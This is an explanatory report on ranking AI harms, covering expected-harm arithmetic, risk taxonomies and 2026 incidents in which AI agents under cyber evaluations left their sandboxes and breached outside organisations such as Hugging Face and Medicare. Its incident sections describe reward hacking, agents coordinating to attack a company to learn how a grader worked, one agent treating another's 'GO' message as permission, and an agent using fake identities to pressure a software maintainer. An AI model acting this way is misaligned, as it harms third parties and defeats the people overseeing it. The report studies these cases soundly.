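# Which AI risks are most pressing in the coming years: malfunction, misuse, job disruption or panic

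## The harms being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in several ways, and people disagree about which harm deserves attention first. A system may malfunction, people may rely on it carelessly or use it to harm others, and employers may replace workers with it. Fear of AI can also do harm, by causing panic or by preventing applications that would have helped people. Governments, companies and researchers cannot give all of these equal money and staff, so how they rank them affects which laws they write and which research they fund.

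An incident in July 2026 illustrates the disagreement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as AI agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called the episode "a Rorschach test", and commentators have interpreted it very differently.

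Some blame the AI itself for the attack. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that this was the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed, and that the field's best scientists still do not know how to prevent such an attack. OpenAI's own account partly supports this view by describing the models' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their assigned tasks.

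Others blame the people who set up the test. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that a model's outputs follow from human decisions, and they count about nine weeks from when OpenAI first saw trouble to the final shutdown. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who says the agent had not run amok but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked.

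A third group worries most about panic. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, holds that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's stories about powerful agents and that the resulting panic has already caused damage. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, warns against basing policy on fear and cites Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, who thinks existing law on cyberattacks may be enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, interviewed for Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), found the rhetoric "very overblown" but still thought the incident worth studying.

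Toner argues that nobody knows how to keep such behaviour from arising. Nguyen and colleagues argue that OpenAI could have stopped the run once the alerts came in, since they see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. Both claims can be true, but hers points to technical research as the remedy and theirs to legal accountability for managers.

### Six harms

The table sets out the candidates, with malicious use in its two forms. The examples are invented.

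| Harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | An AI system behaves in a way that neither its maker nor its user intended | A self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian |
| Incorrect use | A person who means no harm relies on AI for something it does badly, or fails to check it | A patient takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's recommendation |
| Malicious use: AI-assisted attack | A person does the harm, and AI supplies information or labour | A fraudster sends out phishing messages that a model wrote for him |
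| Malicious use: AI-executed attack | A person sets the aim, and an AI agent carries out most of the steps | An extortionist names a hospital, and an agent finds a weakness, gets in and copies the records |
| Labour disruption | People lose jobs, hiring or earnings because AI does the work | A publisher stops taking on junior writers |
| Panic | Alarm about AI, or alarm set off by AI-made content, leads to action out of proportion to the evidence | A faked video of an attack starts a stampede |
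| Chilling | Fear, liability or restriction delays or ends a useful application | A hospital shelves a good scan-reading tool because its lawyers fear a suit |

Malfunction covers two kinds of failure. The car in the table perceives badly. In other cases the system works well but pursues something other than what its maker or user wanted, which researchers call misalignment. On these definitions the Hugging Face breach is a malfunction, because OpenAI wanted hacking only inside the test environment. Woodward's remark shows how much this classification depends on how the intention is worded. The agent did what "solve the test" required but broke the unspoken condition "without leaving the sandbox". If somebody at OpenAI had set out to rob Hugging Face, the same steps would have been an AI-executed attack.

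Panic and chilling overlap because fear can cause both, but chilling can also happen without alarm, when a legal department is cautious or a safety rule catches the wrong person. The breach produced a small example, in which restrictions meant for attackers hindered a defender. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because the guardrails on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept it from analysing the attack. Where alarm leads someone to drop a useful application, the lost benefit belongs under chilling, so that it isn't counted twice.

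Dates matter as well, because a harm that is small now may be large in ten years. In this report, the near term runs to about the end of 2028, and the medium term from then to about 2035. Some authors divide time differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) look ahead to 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts. Rohit Krishnan, in Freethink's *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, sorts problems into today, the medium term and "much later", without giving years.

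### The words "misuse" and "panic"

"Misuse" has no settled meaning. Krishnan defines it as people using AI systems for bad ends, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, also ties it to malicious purpose. That essay draws on the work of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) uses the word more broadly for any unethical use, with malice as only the clearest case. The European Union's AI Act has a still broader category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour, including carelessness. A lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations has misused AI in the Act's sense but not in Krishnan's.

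The choice between senses of "misuse" can by itself change the order of a ranking. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from MIT, gathered 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains. "Malicious actors and misuse" ranks third with 16% of the entries, behind socioeconomic and environmental harms at 19% and failures of AI systems at 26%. Another domain includes "overreliance and unsafe use", with 4% of the entries. If misuse included careless use, those entries could count towards it, and it would rise to second place with 20%. The percentages are rounded, and they measure how often the classifications list a risk, not how much harm it does. A survey that asks people how much they worry about "misuse" has the same ambiguity, and the analyst cannot separate the two senses afterwards. The terms "malicious use" and "incorrect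 use" avoid this problem.

"AI-induced panic" runs together three things that share little beyond the name.

The most common sort of panic is alarm about AI itself. Lind (2026) calls this alarm a panic in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, and Higgins says the same of the reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The label implies that the alarm is out of proportion to the danger, so applying it requires a judgement on the evidence. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anyone who accepts Toner's account will find the bill proportionate or late, while anyone who accepts Higgins's may count it among the harms of the panic. Judging the size of this sort of panic therefore requires first deciding how large the malfunction was.

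AI-made content can also cause alarm about something other than AI, as with the faked attack in the table. The people who flee may have no opinion about AI. Often someone made the video deliberately, in which case the panic is a result of malicious use.

The remaining sense of panic is financial, when news about AI sends investors rushing to sell. Investors can panic without thinking AI is dangerous, because a model that works very well can frighten the shareholders of every firm whose product it replaces. In a flash crash, trading programs react to one another and drive prices down within minutes. This looks similar, but it belongs with malfunction because it doesn't start with a frightened person. Krishnan expects that something like a flash crash could occur in other fields once AI systems are widespread.

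### How existing classifications divide the field

Researchers had divided AI risk in several ways before anyone compared these six harms. Two cases that are hard to classify show where the divisions differ: the Hugging Face breach, and a patient who takes a wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it and he did not check.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from the then-prevailing division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad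 beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which covers how technology and people's incentives shape each other. It includes labour displacement, since AI can make it attractive to replace workers with capital even without a malfunction or misuse.

The breach counts as an accident in this scheme, even in the version that Nguyen and colleagues tell. A risk is structural if the danger would stay much the same had one party behaved differently, but they argue that better decisions at one company would have prevented the harm. To classify the breach as structural, one would have to show that competition or career pressure drove those decisions, as the investigators did with Uber. The patient's case fits the scheme badly. If the chatbot gave a wrong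 dose, that was an accident. But if he read too much into the kind of vague answer everyone knows chatbots give, then no system behaved unexpectedly and nobody acted unethically.

Bengio and colleagues use three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions divide into reliability problems and loss of control, and systemic risks into effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. By "systemic" they mean risks that result from the wide deployment of AI across society. The EU's AI Act uses the word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so this is another term to check before comparing two lists. The breach is plainly a malfunction. It belongs under reliability, with invented facts and faulty code, because Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI did eventually shut its models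 down. The patient's case falls under both malfunctions and systemic risks. Misleading advice is a reliability problem, while "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny, comes under human autonomy.

Besides sorting risks into seven domains, Slattery and colleagues classify each one by its cause. They ask whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The patient's case is unintentional and came after deployment, but the cause could be classed as the AI system, because it gave the answer, or as the human, because he trusted it. A Delphi study, in which experts answer in repeated rounds, has since used the MIT classification to compare risks.

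The breach gives a stranger result, because two of the three questions have opposite answers depending on whom the coder already blames. If the agents caused it, the AI system caused the harm intentionally on the MIT definition, since getting into Hugging Face was a step towards their goal. This holds even if, as OpenAI said in a statement relayed by a separate report in Fortune (2026), they had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". If OpenAI's staff caused it by reducing the safeguards, the cause is human and the harm unintentional. OpenAI did not choose between these accounts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. The timing is easier to code, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage. That puts the case before deployment, with only 13% of the entries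 in the repository.

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original author had presented it, without interpretation, so the totals reflect the vagueness of the originals. AI systems are the stated cause of 41% of the risks and humans of 39%, while the rest have an unclear or different cause. The sources describe 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and leave the intention unspecified for 31%. These figures don't show whether machines or people are the greater danger.

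### Harms missing from the lists

None of the three classifications has a heading for panic or chilling, and none of the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository covers either one. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but they treat this as a difficulty in managing risks, not as one of the risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the closest example. If states feared that AI could find their hidden nuclear missiles and submarines, even a defensive state might escalate first in a crisis. Fear of what AI can do would cause that harm, though the fear might be well founded.

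The omission is understandable, because the compilers set out to list what AI does to people, and panic and chilling are things that people do in response to AI. Compilers also leave out other harms that fall outside their scope. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the governance of the most capable models and say that they leave out labour and many specific forms of misuse. A reader who took their list for a ranking would conclude that jobs do not matter, which they do not claim.

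An exception is AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI* (2023), which has a heading for "Overreaction". The entries there include giving up on economic growth and a "Butlerian jihad" (a revolt against thinking machines, named after the one in the *Dune* novels) that brings down civilisation. Many of the list's entries came from replies to a Twitter post, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. A ranking drawn from the other lists would leave out panic and chilling, whatever the evidence about them turns out to be.

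## How a ranking is calculated

To rank harms, an analyst estimates how likely each one is and how bad it would be, then combines the estimates with simple arithmetic. Most of the disagreement comes from the analyst's other choices: which years to cover, how to compare a death with a lost job, and whether to put the worst harm first or the one that money can best prevent.

### Setting up the comparison

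The analyst starts by choosing a time horizon, since a probability without a period means little. A 2% chance of disaster by 2028 is far more alarming than a 2% chance by 2100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study based on the MIT classification, asked 272 experts to look five years ahead. That period was meant to be short enough for the experts to use visible trends and long enough to allow for a jump in what AI can do. A longer horizon tends to raise the ranking of harms that depend on systems nobody has built yet, because such a harm may have almost no chance of happening by 2028 and a considerable one by 2035. Losses from a steady harm such as fraud grow roughly in proportion to the years covered.

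The next step is to list the outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a risk as a chain from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In one example, the hazard is a model with capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The consequence is the part whose size an analyst can estimate. A list that mixes hazards with events may count the same deaths twice. Saeri and colleagues asked about both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", and they acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

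Politicians may also influence which harms are listed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Any harm removed this way is left out of the ranking, as panic and chilling usually are.

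A ranking then has to put deaths, financial losses and lost privacy on one scale. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, has published the definitions for ten kinds of harm. The scale treats two outcomes on the same level as about equally bad. The middle level starts at one death or a financial loss of $1 million. The top level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Measured in dollars, a death in a catastrophe therefore counts for a tenth as much as a death in a small accident, which is presumably unintended. The researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. The old threshold implied $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues say that the levels may not be equivalent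 across kinds of harm. Any other common unit also requires exchange rates between harms, and a ranking that compares lost jobs with deaths depends heavily on them.

With a period, a list and a scale in place, the analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its loss and adds up the results. The total is the expected harm:

Expected harm = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and L is its loss. Only one of the outcomes can happen. For example, a hypothetical software fault might have a 29% chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500, and a 70% chance of causing no loss. Its expected harm is 2.9 + 5 = 7.9. The 1% outcome contributes more to this total than the 29% outcome. An analyst who considered only the most likely outcome would estimate the harm at zero.

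### Ranking by size or by what effort can prevent

The three harms in this table are invented. Each has a single bad outcome, and the losses are in arbitrary units. The last two columns show what would happen if the same budget were spent entirely on one harm.

| Invented harm | Probability | Loss | Expected harm | Share the budget prevents | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
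| B | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

The order is A, C, B by probability. It is B, C, A by expected harm, because B is 45 times less likely than A but 100 times as bad. It is A, C, B again by harm prevented, because the budget halves A and barely reduces B. The last two rankings differ because of tractability, which is how much of a harm a given amount of effort would prevent.

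Two people may both rank A first, one because it happens so often and the other because spending is effective against it. They would disagree if somebody found a better defence against B. B would rank first once the budget could prevent more than 22.5% of it. Research might find such a defence, which is a reason to spend something on B even while its tractability is low. Few budgets go wholly to one harm, and the first dollar spent on a problem usually does more than the last.

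The standard guides allow either order. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guidelines known as ISO 31000, gives no formula for multiplying probability by size. ISO asks organisations to consider likelihood and magnitude, but also how risks connect, how well existing controls work and how confident the analysts are. When organisations choose a response, they should weigh its benefits against its cost, effort and disadvantages. This comparison is closer to the last column of the table than to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues paraphrase the standard as advising effort in proportion to expected harm, which goes further than the text. With the invented figures, that rule would give B almost half of the budget, though money achieves least there. ISO also warns that a response can introduce new risks. If a safety rule prevents some malfunctions but keeps a useful tool out of hospitals,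 the analyst has to subtract the lost benefit from the harm prevented.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and says the highest risks need the most urgent attention. The accompanying playbook is looser, because in NIST's *Manage* organisations set priorities by "impact, likelihood, or available resources or methods". This wording means they could justify any order in the example. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

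NIST's advice on unacceptable risks overrides the ranking. If a system presents such a risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk sufficiently. If B were such a catastrophe, its low tractability would be a reason to halt the system rather than to spend the money on A. But only someone who controls the system can follow this advice, and a government cannot easily halt a model that fraudsters already run on their own computers.

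Both guides are also written for organisations, whose losses differ from society's. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide to technology risk under which organisations would express different risks in comparable financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among them. A company that ranks risks this way might put an embarrassing chatbot above the replacement of its staff, because it may record the replacement as a saving while the workers bear the loss. NIST's framework does include harm to people and society, and ISO asks organisations to consider stakeholders' views, but a company's ranking under either guide is still not a ranking for society as a whole.

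### Why average scores mislead

A survey can ask for severity scores from one to five and average them, rather than put a figure on every loss. Averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, but on most scales of harm they are very unequal. In MIT FutureTech's published definitions, the upper limits for financial loss on the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, so each level is about 100 times worse than the one before.

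Suppose the same pattern held at every level, with a loss of 1 at level 1, 10,000 at level 3 and 100 million at level 5. One risk is certain to cause a level 3 loss, and another is equally likely to cause a level 1 or a level 5 loss. Both have an average score of 3, but the expected harm is 10,000 for the first and about 50 million for the second, 5,000 times as much.

A similar but much smaller difference appears in the results of Saeri and colleagues. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" both average 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second a 16.6% chance. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real. Readers can still see it because the experts spread 100 points over the five levels instead of picking one, and the researchers reported the chance of catastrophe beside the average.

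Converting each level into a loss before averaging would remove the flaw. It would also show how vague the top level is. Catastrophic financial losses range from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so a risk's expected harm could vary a hundredfold depending on where in that range the analyst places the catastrophe.

### Four further choices that change the order

Some of the harm on a list would happen without AI. Suppose C is a kind of fraud that criminals would have had a 0.2 probability of managing with older tools. AI then adds only 0.1 to the probability, and counting only this added harm lowers C's expected harm from 12 to 4, below A's. For malicious use, the added harm depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means. A bank deciding what to spend on fraud defences needs the 12, while a legislator considering whether to restrict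 a model needs the 4. Added harm can be negative when a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. NIST points out that such comparisons need a human baseline, which is hard to establish systematically because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform them differently.

Discounting gives later harm less weight by dividing a loss t years away by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly rate. Suppose A and C would happen this year and B in 2035, nine years from now. At a rate of 5%, B's expected harm falls from 20 to about 13, and B stays in first place. At 10%, it falls to about 8.5, and B comes last. Discounting makes sense for money because a sum invested today can pay for a larger loss later. Whether a death in 2035 matters less than a death today is a moral question that returns on investment do not settle. The rate hardly matters in a ranking that ends in 2028,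 because two years at 5% reduce a loss by only about 9%.

A 2% chance of losing 1,000 also has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 20. Someone who thinks a society could absorb the smaller loss but might never recover from the larger one will want to give extreme outcomes extra weight. If every unit of loss from B counts five times, the harm prevented by spending on B rises from 1.0 to 5.0, and B overtakes A even in the ranking by tractability. But this gives extra weight to the estimate with the least evidence behind it. ISO says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and that this matters most when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining several techniques in such cases.

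The sums so far have treated the harms as separate, but one can cause another. Chin gives the example of mass unemployment that leads to political instability. The expected harms of linked risks can still be added together if each loss is counted only once, but the link changes how much harm prevention avoids. Suppose B happens only as a result of A, so that halving A halves B. Spending on A then prevents 4.5 of A's harm and 10 of B's, or 14.5 in all. An analyst who counted B's harm as part of A's would put A's expected harm at 29 and rank it first by size too.

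Links between risks also affect the chance that at least one disaster happens. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they had a common cause, so that either all of them happened or none did, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about this probability, and they warn readers not to assume that it is high.

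### The case against multiplying guesses

For several of the harms, nobody has good numbers to put into the formula. Past cases can support an estimate for common frauds, but there are none for a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about risks without such a record, and they describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

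Multiplication makes the problem worse. If the probability and the loss could each be ten times too high, their product could be a hundred times too high. In the invented example, B leads only if its probability is above 1.2%, and it comes last if its probability is below 0.9%. Hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. People may still rely on the result as a measurement because it looks like one.

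The usual reply is that people who leave the numbers out are still guessing. A legislature that spends all its money on one risk and none on another is acting as though the second were unlikely, minor or impossible to reduce, and outsiders cannot check which. When the estimates are written down, two opponents may find that they agree about the losses and disagree only about one probability.

Some decisions don't require a ranking, such as whether to take a cheap precaution that helps against all three harms. NIST's advice to stop also depends on whether a risk is acceptable, not on its rank. But when there isn't enough money to address every harm, somebody has to choose, and that choice involves a judgement about how likely and how large the harms are, even if nobody states it.

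The objection is stronger against reporting a single figure. If B's probability could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, its expected harm lies between 2 and 200, so B could rank first or last. ISO asks analysts to document their assumptions and the limits of their techniques, and to report both to decision-makers. For B, analysts could also report that it ranks first if its probability exceeds 1.2%. Decision-makers would then need to judge only whether the probability is above 1.2%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value.

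## Autonomous systems that malfunction

Estimates of the expected harm from malfunction can draw on more evidence than a year ago. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of real organisations. Nearly all of the known break-ins happened during training or testing, and the damage was small. They still help in ranking malfunction against other risks, because investigators could trace how the failures began and what limited the harm.

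### How a task turns into harm

People sometimes give a system a goal that differs from what they want. OpenAI describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to hit the same targets over and over for points instead of finishing the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend.

An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing a sensible goal. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two examples from ordinary use. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A coding agent wiped a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.

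In other cases, the people who set up the system make the mistake. They leave open a connection they meant to close, or tell the agent something false about where it is running, and the agent does harm while following its instructions. The 2018 Uber crash is another example, because engineers had switched off the emergency brake.

Finally, a system may handle some conditions badly, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Agents can also misread their surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.

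Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunctions". Misalignment normally includes badly specified goals and agents exceeding their authority, but not faulty set-ups or misread conditions. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent had been right about its situation. For example, an agent that attacks a real company because its instructions describe everything it can reach as simulated has made a mistake of fact. The attack would be misalignment if the agent had already concluded that the target was real and off limits.

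### The attack on Hugging Face

Several of these causes combined in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

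The test required each agent to break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right string by cheating, but some had read the published paper about the test and inferred that a grader would also check how they had found it.

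Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents' written reasoning supports calling this misalignment. One agent noted that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued because of the goal. Another hesitated until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as permission. Others refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The agents that went ahead often had the relevant facts, so confusion about where they were cannot explain the whole episode.

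The exact numbers are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The main victim was Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company published it before knowing who was behind the attack. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material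 into a public dataset. The agents also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. This was a serious breach for one company, but human intruders also cause breaches of this kind.

### Other breaches in 2026

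OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment.

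The most serious damage came from four runs of one test whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another test, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In a third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

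Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributes them to misconfigured test environments, though it is an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor and does not give the OECD's official view. That explanation fits the research model well, since it treated its targets as simulated and stopped after working out that one was real.

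The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four runs the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic writes that models which carried on did so because they assumed the real system was part of the exercise, yet its detailed account includes this reasoning for only two of the four runs. The other two look more like misalignment. Mythos 5 falls in between, because it recognised in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was not on the real internet. Anthropic says that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

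The breach with the greatest political effect involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The company says the model did not access personal health records.

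Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports a further breach in New South Wales, which OpenAI disclosed to the state government within 48 hours.

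Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in May a misconfigured test environment gave a Google Gemini model access to the internet, where it breached three real companies. This case is known mainly at second hand. The article also reports that in July an Anthropic model made up an anonymous tip about a homicide and submitted it to the Philadelphia police.

The other Gemini case comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian technology blog post that relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. The research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when a task has no solution by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and telling them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the collection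 of problems, for administrators' credentials and internal records. Nobody had told them to hack anything. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

Evidence about Meta is more limited. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and reached outside systems in July and August. It counts five known cases across the three companies' disclosures. This is enough evidence to include Meta among the companies affected, but not to judge how much damage its agents did.

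### Ten runs out of 122

People found most of these cases by searching old records for break-ins, so it is hard to say how often agents behave this way. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, allows a rough estimate. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread over ten of the runs.

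In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Some of the actions had limited effects in the real world, but AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for all the incidents. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in a single run, so the number of Mythos 5 runs in the table is calculated by subtracting that run from the total.

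| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate is 8.2%, or about one run in twelve. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity that one Mythos 5 agent had started. The result is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate failures would be, and the true uncertainty is wider than the standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%, which assumes independent runs.

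The rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The task was to break into something, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. The error does not explain every case, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the information they needed. The public cannot buy these models in this configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

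After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A reduction of that size would lower the 8.2% in AISI's test to less than one run in a thousand, but nobody has shown that the same factor applies there. Most people also do not ask an agent to hack anything.

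Anthropic counted successful break-ins at outside organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was almost 2,000 times higher, but AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded. Neither figure belongs in an estimate of expected harm from agents that answer email or write software.

There are reports of agents malfunctioning in ordinary use, but no reliable figure for how often it happens. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The ledger lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out in that time and how many incidents went unreported. The median delay before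 disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, so the ledger cannot be used to reliably separate misalignment from faulty set-ups.

### The damage so far and the damage feared
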